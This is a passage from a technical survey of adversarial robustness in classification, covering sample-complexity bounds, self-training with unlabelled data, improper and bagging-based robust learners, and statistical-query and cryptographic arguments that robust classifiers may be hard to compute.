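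1. A candidate with robust error above $\eta$ passes this test on a random example with probability below $1-\eta$. It passes on all $n$ examples with probability below $(1-\eta)^n \le e^{-\eta n}$.
2. There are at most $N$ such candidates, so the probability that any of them passes on every example is below $Ne^{-\eta n}$.
3. This is at most $\delta$ once $n \ge (\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/\eta$.

The formula is the same as for ordinary learning, because the argument relies only on each candidate either passing or failing on each example. Bubeck and colleagues' full theorem covers cases where the best candidate has some robust error, and they extend it to continuous families.

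They also point out that the hard case in the Gaussian model is essentially a family of $2^d$ distributions. With $N = 2^d$, $\ln N$ is about $0.69d$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. For $d = 10{,}000$, 1% robust error and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 690,000 examples. Averaging needs only five because it uses the structure of this task.

For families of this size, the bound rules out a data requirement that grows exponentially with $d$, but it is too high to show whether real training sets are large enough. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters has $\ln N \approx 220$ million, so the formula gives 22 billion images. It would give just as high a figure for ordinary accuracy, yet networks reach 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images.

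Work from 2026, including Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gives similar guarantees for infinite classes and all distributions. These worst-case results are compatible with the Gaussian model. Learning a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions can take on the order of 10,000 examples even without an attacker, but the Gaussian model is an unusually easy case for ordinary learning, and requiring robustness removes much of that advantage.

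### Unlabelled data

In the Gaussian model, almost none of the extra examples need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* for a method called self-training. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones. It then averages the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, to get the final weights.

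This works even when many of the guesses are wrong. If a third are wrong, they cancel half of the right ones, and the average contains about $\theta/3$ instead of $\theta$. Scaling all the weights by the same factor does not change a linear classifier's answers. The noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the weights end up pointing in nearly the right direction.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proved that one labelled example and a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones are enough for 1% robust error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also shows that a single label is enough in this model. The learner needs about as many inputs as before, so robustness still requires more data, but the extra data doesn't need labels.

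Uesato and colleagues tested this on two image datasets by hiding most of the training labels. On CIFAR-10, they used 4,000 labelled images and up to 32,000 unlabelled ones, with attacks of radius 8/255. On SVHN, they used 1,000 labelled images and up to 60,000 unlabelled ones, with attacks of radius 0.01.

| Accuracy under attack | Few labels only | Few labels plus unlabelled images | Same images, all labelled |
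|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The unlabelled images gave more than 90% of the improvement that labelled images gave. Carmon and colleagues got a similar result when they added 531,000 SVHN images without their labels. Accuracy under attack rose by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

Carmon and colleagues also added 500,000 unlabelled images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, using a classifier to choose them from a much larger web collection. Accuracy under attack at radius 8/255 rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method trained on CIFAR-10 alone. But the extra data helped only when combined with robust training. An ordinary network trained on the same enlarged set was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. Later work used generated images instead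 of collected ones.

Irrelevant unlabelled inputs make the method less efficient. Carmon and colleagues studied a version of the Gaussian model where only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task. They found that the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs as when all are relevant. If half are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant inputs and so four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

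### When more data widens the gap

More data can also increase the difference between robust and ordinary models on clean inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for linear classifiers in a Gaussian model. They limited the size of each weight and used the loss $-y(w \cdot x)$, which keeps falling as $y(w \cdot x)$ rises. Ordinary training then gives every coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the sign of that coordinate's average over the training data, where each input is first multiplied by its label. Adversarial training does the same for coordinates whose average is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, and gives the others a weight of zero.

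Suppose that every coordinate has the same true mean $\mu$. If $\epsilon$ is greater than $\mu$, more data always widens the gap. With few examples, many of the measured averages exceed $\epsilon$ by chance, so adversarial training keeps those coordinates. With more examples, the averages settle near $\mu$, and adversarial training discards more of the coordinates that ordinary training still uses. If $\epsilon$ is less than $\mu$, the gap widens at first and then shrinks to zero.

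Neither case is strong evidence that extra data makes robust classifiers less accurate. When $\epsilon$ is greater than $\mu$, the attacker can make the two classes identical, so no robust classifier exists and the first explanation applies. When $\epsilon$ is less than $\mu$, the loss gap can widen without affecting accuracy. With the earlier values of $d = 10{,}000$, $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 6$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$, Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that the gap grows until at least 53 examples. By then, both models classify clean inputs almost perfectly, and the loss differs only because one model's scores are higher.

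On CIFAR-10, the extra images seem to have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. Carmon and colleagues' robust network reached 89.7%, up from 84.9% for the earlier method. Ordinary training reached 95.2% on the original images in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and 96.4% on the enlarged set. The gap therefore fell from about 10 points to about 7, although this comparison is rough because the networks came from different experiments.

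### A cost that remains with unlimited data

Recent results for a different kind of distribution separate the cost of limited data from the cost of the attack itself. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the probability of each label changes smoothly from one input to the next. They studied excess error, meaning the robust error minus the lowest possible ordinary error. The smallest excess error that any method can guarantee is the sum of two terms. One falls as the number of examples $n$ grows, exactly as in ordinary learning, and the other depends on the attack radius $r$ and stays the same however large $n$ is. In one case with one-dimensional inputs, the sum is, up to constant factors,

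$$n^{-1/2} + r^{3/4}.$$

If those factors are about 1 and $r = 0.01$, the second term is about 0.03, and the first falls to that level at about 1,000 examples. With fewer examples, the attack at most doubles the excess error. With many more, the attack accounts for nearly all of the excess error, and further data hardly helps. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, earlier found the same kind of split for regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class.

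Zhang and colleagues also found that a method can have the best possible ordinary error rate without having the best robust one. If $r = n^{-1/2}$ in the same one-dimensional case, the best robust excess error shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$, but only like $n^{-1/3}$ for methods that also keep the best ordinary rate. At a million examples, the second error is about 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants.

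These rates are for the hardest distributions that satisfy the smoothness assumptions, in which many inputs lie near a boundary where the two labels are almost equally likely. The distances between classes in CIFAR-10 suggest that few photographs lie near such a boundary. If so, the error that more data cannot remove would be much smaller for photographs than these rates imply.

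## The view that robustness needs no extra data in the worst case

Schmidt and colleagues chose their Gaussian model to be easy for ordinary learning. Learning theorists more often ask how many examples a learner needs to succeed on even the least favourable distribution. Two papers independently proved in 2026 that, by this measure, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. The first result on the question, from 2019, showed that one method, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), can fail however many examples it gets.

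In this setting, the learner knows the perturbation set of every input and a class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, but not the distribution. Robust error is measured against the original label, and $\epsilon$ is an error rate rather than a perturbation radius. In the realizable case, some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and the learner must achieve robust error below $\epsilon$. In the agnostic case, the class may contain no robust classifier, and the learner's robust error must be within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class. A proper learner, such as RERM, must output a classifier from the class, while an improper learner may output any classifier, including a majority vote.

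### A class that defeats every proper learner

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a class of VC dimension one that no proper learner can learn robustly. For a given number of examples $m$, they take $3m$ inputs, all labelled $+1$, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of $m$ of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs $-1$ on a single perturbed version of each chosen input and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers output $-1$ on the same point.

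To label two points in all four ways, the class would need one classifier that outputs $-1$ at both and another that outputs $-1$ only at the first. Those two would share a weak spot, but no two classifiers in the class do, so the VC dimension is at most one. Ordinary learning is trivial because every classifier labels all $3m$ inputs correctly.

Suppose the distribution is uniform over $2m$ of the inputs, and the learner does not know which. One classifier has all its weak spots near the other $m$ inputs, so its robust error is zero. A learner with $m$ examples sees at most half of the distribution's $2m$ inputs. It must output a classifier with $m$ weak spots, and it can do no better than placing them among the $2m$ inputs it has not seen. Half of these unseen inputs belong to the distribution, so about $m/2$ of the weak spots fall near inputs that count toward the error, and the robust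 error averages at least 1/4. RERM does no better, even though it reaches zero robust error on the training set.

With many more examples, the learner would eventually see all $2m$ inputs and could avoid them. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined the classes for every positive integer $m$ into a single class, which still has VC dimension one. For any proper learner and any number of examples, some distribution then gives the learner a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

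The difficulty arises because the learner must choose a single member of the class. At every point, at least two of any three different classifiers from the class for one value of $m$ output $+1$, because no two of them output $-1$ at the same point. Their majority vote therefore has zero robust error, but it is not in the class.

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that classes with a finite projection number $k$ do allow proper robust learning. For any finite collection of members of such a class, some member agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than $1/k$ of them dissent. The learner can then replace the vote with that member, but needs about $k \log k$ times as many examples. Montasser and colleagues' class has no finite projection number. Thousands of its members can vote with at most one dissenter at any point, and still no member matches their majority vote everywhere.

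### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. In the realizable case, their method has four steps:

1. Run RERM on every group of training examples of a certain size, proportional to $d$.
2. Gather every allowed perturbation of every training example. There may be infinitely many, but the classifiers from step 1 produce only finitely many patterns of answers on them, so one point for each pattern is enough.
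3. Find a classifier from step 1 that is wrong on less than a third of these points, give more weight to the points it gets wrong, and repeat with the new weights. This procedure is called boosting. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at each point.
4. Keep a small random selection of the chosen classifiers, just large enough that the majority is still right at every point.

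The size of that selection depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. About $d^*$ voters are enough, and RERM trained each on about $d$ examples, so roughly $d \cdot d^*$ training examples determine the vote. Because so few examples can produce only a limited number of different votes, it is unlikely that any of these votes fits the entire training set by luck. The resulting bound is about $d \cdot d^*/\epsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

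For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is proportional to $d$, but for some classes it is as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. With $d = 10$, the product $d \cdot d^*$ can be 20,470, while the corresponding factor in ordinary learning is 10. The method is also too slow to be practical, since step 1 takes on the order of $10^{30}$ runs of RERM with 1,000 training examples and $d = 10$. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a better method or a better analysis could remove the exponential dependence on $d$.

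### Matching the ordinary rates

In August 2026, Montasser removed it in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The method is a version of bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s. It many times draws a random sample, with replacement, from an initial stretch of the training data and runs RERM on it, then takes a majority vote over the results. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same rate with a slightly different vote, in which a coin flip decides whether each training example goes into a given subset. AI models helped with the proofs in both cases, and Hanneke and Shaeiri credit the main ideas to their long exchanges with the models.

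Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed for a given confidence is $d/\epsilon$ in the realizable case and $d/\epsilon^2$ in the agnostic case. These are the rates for ordinary learning, and no robust learner can improve on them for all perturbation sets, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can change nothing. With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, these rates give 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. The 2019 bound for the realizable case could be as high as 2 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

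Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of about $\log^2 m$ for $m$ examples, which Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid. They bound the learner's robust error, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class and $C$ is a constant. If $R^*$ is zero, the square root disappears and the realizable rate remains. If $R^*$ is large, as it is for present image networks, the square root dominates and the number of examples grows like $1/\epsilon^2$.

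Voting succeeds where a single RERM fails because the classifiers tend to make errors at different points. Each one may be wrong somewhere in the perturbation set of a new input, but Montasser (2026) proved that for most inputs, only a small share of the classifiers are wrong at any one perturbed point. The class with private weak spots is an extreme case, in which no two classifiers are wrong at the same point.

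### The counting proof

For the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri use a learner that runs RERM on all $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ training examples and takes a majority vote. To estimate its error, they leave out one example, build the vote from the others, and check whether an attacker can make the vote mislabel the left-out example. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which the attacker succeeds. Each left-out example is equivalent to a new one, so the expected robust error is the expected value of $q/m$. They prove that $q$ is at most $60d$ for every training set that some classifier in the class fits robustly.

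For each of the $q$ examples, the proof fixes one perturbed point $z_i$ at which the vote is wrong. It then counts subsets in two steps.

**Many subsets produce many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example $i$. The vote over those subsets is wrong at $z_i$, so at least half of them, or a quarter of all subsets, give a classifier that is wrong there. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at $q/4$ or more of the $q$ points. No classifier can be wrong at more than $q$ points, so the average can reach $q/4$ only if at least 1/16 of the subsets give a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more.

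**Few subsets can produce the same errors.** Each classifier has a pattern of right and wrong answers at the $q$ points. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns when $q \ge d$, by a standard result called Sauer's lemma. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^m/\big(16\,(eq/d)^d\big)$ subsets. But a subset that contains example $i$ cannot give an error at $z_i$, because RERM fits its own training examples throughout their perturbation sets. Every subset behind this pattern must omit all of the examples on which the pattern has an error, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

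$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $q$, while the right side grows only as a power of $q$. At $q = 60d$, the left side is $4{,}096^d$ and the right side is about $16 \times 163^d$. The left side is already larger when $d = 1$, and the gap widens as $q$ or $d$ increases, so $q$ must be less than $60d$.

The proof uses the attacker's options only to choose one point $z_i$ for each example, so the size and shape of the perturbation sets do not affect the bound. However, the bound has a large constant. With $d = 10$, it guarantees an average robust error of 1% only at about 60,000 examples.

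A further step turns this average into a guarantee that holds with high probability. It builds a separate vote from each of many initial segments of the data, then takes a majority of those votes. In the agnostic case, a simple majority is too crude, so Hanneke and Shaeiri use held-out examples to choose the share of votes needed for each answer.

### The cost in RERM calls

A vote over all $2^m$ subsets is impossible to compute for any realistic $m$, but a vote over a random selection of them is enough. With Montasser's method, the number of RERM calls is proportional to $d^*$, plus a term for the desired confidence. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike the boosting rounds of the 2019 method.

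Ordinary learning needs only three calls to a training procedure. The learner splits the data into three equal blocks, trains a classifier that makes no errors on each block, and takes a majority vote of the three classifiers. In *Majority-of-Three* (2024), Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that this achieves the best possible error on average, which a single such classifier cannot guarantee. They conjectured that it also achieves the best high-probability bound, and *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) gives a proof.

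Montasser proved that robust learning has no such shortcut. For every $d$ and every number of examples, there are classes with VC dimension $d$ and $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ that require at least $d^*$ calls. Any learner that makes fewer calls has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. For $d = 10$, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls.

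In the construction, every perturbed point has a correct label and a list of at most $2^d - 1$ classifiers that get it wrong. The target classifier is on none of the lists that the attacker can use, but the class is so large that RERM is unlikely to return it. If $d = 1$, each list has room for one classifier. Suppose that the learner makes two calls and receives $f_1$ and $f_2$. The attacker can then use a point with label $+1$ that only $f_1$ gets wrong, and a point with label $-1$ that only $f_2$ gets wrong:

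| Classifier | Point with label $+1$ | Point with label $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $f_2$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $f_3$, from a third call | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| Majority of the three | $+1$ | $-1$ |

Neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ distinguishes the two points, so a learner with only these two classifiers cannot tell which point has which label. The construction also scrambles the points' positions, and more examples do not help because a new input almost always comes from a region absent from the training data. With a third classifier, the majority is right at both points. For larger $d$, the attacker divides the returned classifiers between two lists in the same way, which works for up to $2(2^d-1)$ of them, one fewer than $d^*$.

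This limit applies only to learners that can access the class only through RERM. A learner that knew the whole class would need neither calls nor data here, since it could determine the correct label of every perturbed point. An exponential number of calls is also not typical. Montasser notes that $d^*$ equals $d$ for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers, and is at most polynomial in $d$ for feed-forward networks with threshold units. But each call represents a complete run of adversarial training, so if $d^*$ for a large network is close to its number of parameters, the guarantee requires millions of runs.

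More data can replace some calls when the perturbation sets are finite. Montasser cites a bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showing that a single call is enough with about $d \log k/\epsilon$ examples if no perturbation set has more than $k$ members. At radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image file can take at most 17 values, so $k$ is at most $17^{3072}$ and its natural logarithm is about 8,700. RERM therefore succeeds on such images with enough data, but its guarantee may require thousands of times more data than a vote. Montasser and colleagues showed that for some classes a proper learner does need more data by a factor of $\log k$. They did not know whether these include any class of practical neural networks.

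Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining several adversarially trained networks by vote, which they compare to using a larger model. They hope this would reduce robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers the robust error on training images but raises it on new ones. Their theorem does not show whether it would, because it assumes that RERM finds the best classifier exactly and that the vote includes enough classifiers.

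### Why the Gaussian model still needs more data

In the worst case, learning a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions to 1% error takes about a million examples, ignoring constants, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model needs one example for ordinary learning and five for robust learning. Both numbers are so far below a million that the worst-case rate does not usefully limit the ratio between them. Taking a vote among several classifiers cannot close this gap, because Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also applies to improper learners, which may output classifiers that are not linear.

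Robust learning can also need less data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all possible classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension and is impossible to learn in the ordinary sense. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust. In the realizable case, a single example is then enough to determine which answer is right.

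The amount of data needed for robustness thus depends on the class, the perturbation sets and the distribution. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open how to characterize this amount for a particular class and choice of perturbation sets. Experiments such as Schmidt and colleagues' tests on subsets of CIFAR-10 are better evidence about photographs than any worst-case rate.

### The one-bit attacker

Gourdeau and colleagues' impossibility result for an attacker who flips a single bit depends on the true-label definition. Their simplest example uses rules that label an input by copying one of its bits. Suppose the true rule copies either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules fit every example, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Once the attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer is wrong under one of them. Any classifier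 therefore has a true-label robust error of at least 50% under at least one of the two rules.

Under the original-label definition, every rule that copies a bit has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can flip that bit. The learner can therefore match the best rule in the class without seeing any data, which is all the agnostic guarantee requires, but the rule it picks is useless. If the two bits are equally often 0 and 1, no classifier, even outside the class, has a robust error below 50%, because the attacker can turn both 00 and 11 into 01.

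Gourdeau and colleagues found a similar problem with no special relation between the bits. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the list has 40 bits. A random input then has label 1 about once in a trillion times, so a million examples will almost certainly all have label 0 and reveal nothing about the list. Yet more than half of all inputs have at least 20 of the 40 bits set to 1, so an attacker who can flip 20 bits can change their true label to 1. The learner does not know which inputs these are, and its true-label robust error is high for some lists. Under the original-label definition, a classifier that always outputs 0 is almost perfect, because almost every original input has label 0.

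For inputs of $n$ bits, they proved that polynomially many examples are enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly if the attacker can flip at most about $\log n$ bits and the distribution is reasonably even. A monotone conjunction is true when every bit on a particular list is 1. If the list is short, the learner can identify it from the data, and if it is long, the attacker can rarely turn on all the missing bits. If the number of flips grows faster than $\log n$, polynomially many examples are no longer enough, even when all inputs are equally likely.

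Both examples rely on perturbations that change the true label. Small perturbations to photographs rarely change the label, so Gourdeau and colleagues' result is no reason to expect that robust image classification needs more data.

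## The view that robust classifiers are too hard to compute

The guarantees for RERM cover how many examples it needs, but not how much computation. The third explanation is that computation is the obstacle, because finding a robust classifier may require searching through exponentially many candidates. The evidence comes mainly from constructed tasks that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but seem intractable to learn robustly.

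### Algorithms that see only averages

Nobody knows how to prove that a learning task of this kind is too hard for every efficient algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues proved it for a large family, the statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. An SQ algorithm receives averages over the data distribution rather than individual examples. It specifies a function with values between 0 and 1, such as "1 if the third pixel is bright and the label is 'cat', otherwise 0", and receives the function's average with an error of up to $\tau$. A learner with real data can estimate the answers to $T$ such queries from about $T/\tau^2$ examples, so a thousand queries with errors of up to 0.01 require about ten million examples.

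Most learning methods in use belong to this family, including gradient descent, because each of its steps depends on an average of quantities computed separately for each example. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception, but Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail on the paper's task too, because the distances from a new input to the examples have almost the same distribution for each class.

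The SQ family famously leaves out one efficient method, Gaussian elimination, which is the schoolbook way to solve simultaneous equations. Suppose a label records whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of $n$ bits is odd or even. Almost any average over the examples is the same whichever subset is hidden, so an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries. But each example gives a linear equation about the subset, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations with slightly more than $n$ examples. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues knew of no exponential SQ lower bound that an efficient algorithm had beaten, except on linear equations of this type.

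### Two classes hidden in a Gaussian

Their task hides the difference between the classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional Gaussian. It starts with two distributions on the number line that share many moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) but never take the same value. A small example is:

- **A** takes the values $1$ and $-1$ with probability 1/2 each.
- **B** takes the value $0$ with probability 2/3, and $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each.

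A and B both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, the same as a standard bell curve. They first differ at the fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. Yet every value of A is at least 0.73 from every value of B. If A has $m$ points and B has $m+1$, suitably placed and weighted, both match the bell curve in the first $2m-1$ moments, so with ten and eleven points they agree on 19 moments. The gap between their values shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$.

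The full construction takes four more steps:

1. Blur both distributions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $1/m$. The noise is much smaller than the gap, so a single value still almost always shows which distribution it came from.
2. Pick $k$ perpendicular directions at random in a space of $d$ dimensions, and keep them secret.
3. To draw an example of the first class, draw its coordinate along each secret direction from A. For the second class, use B. In all other directions, both classes follow the ordinary bell curve.
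4. Add one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number $\rho$ for the second.

The last coordinate makes ordinary learning trivial, since a linear classifier can use it to separate the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move an input by $\rho$ can erase the difference between the classes in that coordinate, and the classifier then has to use the secret directions. Someone who knew those directions could still classify inputs very reliably. With the unblurred A and B above and $k = 100$, inputs from different classes are at least 7.3 apart, so no attacker with a radius below 3.6 could make them coincide.

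The learner does not know the secret directions, and averages hardly help to find them. In 10,000 dimensions, a random guess typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with any one secret direction. Along the guessed direction, a discrepancy in the $j$th moment is multiplied by about $0.01^j$. If the first 19 moments match, the first discrepancy is in the 20th, where the factor is about $10^{-40}$. A query can therefore detect the secret directions only if it is already close to them. The space contains exponentially many sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query can rule out only a tiny share of them.

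Bubeck and colleagues proved that an SQ algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$, even if the answers are far more precise than any polynomial number of examples could make them. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only about $d$ examples, by the bound for finite families of classifiers. The same gap exists for $\ell_\infty$ attacks after a fixed linear transformation of the data.

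The robust classifier in this task tolerates only perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt{\log d}$, while the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$. For $d = 3{,}072$, these lengths are about 2.8 and 55, ignoring constants.

### The lattice objection

In 2021, Diakonikolas and Kane, and separately Zadik, Song and co-workers, showed that a method outside the SQ family can find some hidden directions efficiently. Suppose the coordinate along a single secret direction is always a whole number. Any $d+1$ examples in $d$ dimensions have a weighted sum equal to zero, with weights that are easy to calculate. The same weighted sum of the secret coordinates is also zero, which gives an equation with known coefficients and whole-number unknowns. Lattice-basis reduction, a 1982 method for finding short combinations of vectors, solves such equations in polynomial time. It uses the exact values of individual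 examples, which are lost when examples are averaged.

This weakens the general argument from SQ bounds. Bubeck and colleagues had written that an efficient algorithm for a real-valued problem like theirs would be a remarkable breakthrough, and such algorithms now exist for closely related problems. But lattice-basis reduction works only if the noise in the secret coordinate is exponentially small. In their task, $m$ is a small power of $d$, so the noise of $1/m$ is far too large. The lower bound for SQ algorithms is still a theorem, but the claim that the task is hard for all algorithms remains a conjecture.

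### Tasks built from cryptography

Cryptography gives evidence against all efficient algorithms, but that evidence depends on unproved assumptions. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts with a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. For example, the generator might turn 500 bits into 1,000. One class consists of the generator's outputs, and the other consists of random 1,000-bit strings. At most $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings are outputs, so a random string is almost never near an output. A classifier that checks for an output within 50 flipped bits is right even after an attacker flips 50 bits, except on at most about one random string in two billion.

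That classifier has to search through up to $2^{500}$ outputs, and by the definition of the generator no efficient classifier can replace it. Even someone who knew the generator completely could not classify inputs in a reasonable time, so the obstacle does not lie in learning. Bubeck and colleagues had left this case out of their list of four explanations, and they proposed changing the first to "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists".

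Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, proved without any unproved assumption that this failure can occur. They take a random function $g$ that assigns one bit to every string $x$. An input of the first class is the pair $(x, g(x))$, and an input of the second is $x$ with the opposite bit. They encode each pair with an error-correcting code, so it can still be read after an attacker flips up to an eighth of the encoded bits. They then add an unprotected bit that gives the label.

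The unprotected bit makes the task trivial until an attacker overwrites it. After that, a classifier has to compute $g(x)$. If $x$ has 50 bits, $g$ has about $10^{15}$ independent values, and no program much shorter than a full table of these values can predict them noticeably better than guessing. A classifier with the table can decode the input to recover $x$ and look up $g(x)$.

### Classifiers that exist but resist discovery

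A task fits the third explanation better if an efficient robust classifier exists but is intractable to find. Bubeck and colleagues tried to construct such a task with the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a number modulo $N$, the product of two large primes, and outputs one bit for each result. Anyone who knows the two primes can recognise the generator's outputs, but a learner who does not know them would have to recognise squares modulo $N$, which cryptographers assume to be intractable.

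Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Knowing the primes helps a classifier recognise an intact output, but does not obviously help with a damaged one. The classifier has to try undoing every possible set of flips, which takes about 8 trillion attempts for five flips in 1,000 bits and about $10^{85}$ for 50. It is therefore efficient only if the attacker can flip no more than a fixed number of bits. It is a long-standing open question in number theory whether the primes help when the last part of the output is missing.

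They fix this by replacing the random function $g$ with a pseudorandom function, which anyone holding a short secret key can compute quickly but which looks random to everyone else. The robust classifier ignores the exposed label bit, decodes the rest and applies the key. It is efficient and tolerates flips in an eighth of the encoded bits. Once the attacker overwrites the label bit, a learner without the key cannot do better than guessing, however many examples it has seen. The construction needs only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and which nearly all of cryptography depends on.

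Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simpler proof from the slightly weaker assumption that some class of rules is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. If that class is hard even for a learner that can ask for the label of any input it chooses, robust learning is also hard for such a learner. They also noted that, under the true-label definition with real-valued inputs, a learner may be unable to compute the robust error on its training set however long it runs, because it would have to check infinitely many points.

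### When the perturbation itself creates the difficulty

In the tasks so far, the attacker does very little, because the problem was already hard and ordinary learners avoided it by using the exposed label. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this about their pseudorandom function task, and they give another task in which clean inputs are easy to classify without an exposed label.

The inputs of the first class are the codewords of a linear code, which are the bit strings that satisfy a set of parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones among certain bits. The second class consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. From enough clean examples, Gaussian elimination recovers the entire code, so the learner can classify new inputs perfectly and even generate examples of both classes. The attacker then flips a few bits at random. A typical check involves about half of the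 bits, so a few dozen flips are enough to make its result meaningless.

An efficient robust classifier exists if the designer of the task hides some sparse checks in the code. Suppose that the strings have 28,800 bits and that 3,600 of the valid checks involve only 19 bits each. A clean codeword passes all of these sparse checks, and flipping every bit makes it fail all of them because 19 is odd. If each bit appears in at most 19 of the sparse checks, an attacker who flips 60 bits can change at most 1,140 results. An attacked codeword then fails at most 1,140 checks and an attacked flipped codeword fails at least 2,460, so a majority vote of the checks always classifies the input correctly.

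The learner can work out which checks are valid but cannot find the sparse ones among their $2^{7200}$ combinations. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is intractable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish slightly corrupted codewords of a random code from random strings. Degwekar and colleagues also consider a different random code with more noise, which corrupts around a tenth of the bits, and conclude that no efficient robust classifier exists, although an inefficient one does. This requires a stronger assumption, that the problem stays hard even after unlimited advance study of the code. They also give versions that place an $\ell_\infty$ limit on the attacker and are based on learning with errors, a similar problem that uses whole numbers modulo a large $q$ instead of bits.

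### Which assumptions still stand

AI systems settled several famous conjectures in computer science and cryptography in 2026, so the assumptions behind these results need checking.

| Task | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions in a Gaussian | None, but covers only SQ algorithms | Proved |
| Random function with a code | None | Proved |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | One-way functions exist | Open |
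| Blum–Blum–Shub generator | Squares modulo $N$ are hard to recognise | Open, but false for large quantum computers |
| Corrupted codewords | Learning parity with noise is hard | Open |
| Corrupted codewords modulo $q$ | Learning with errors is hard | Open, with new quantum attacks on related problems |

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ, so it is unlikely to come soon. The best algorithms that Degwekar and colleagues cite for learning parity with noise take slightly less than exponential time, which is far from efficient.

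The assumption about squares depends on $N$ being hard to factor. In September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents raised the public factoring record from 829 bits to 896, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. They adapted existing software, so the record does not suggest that much larger numbers are easy to factor.

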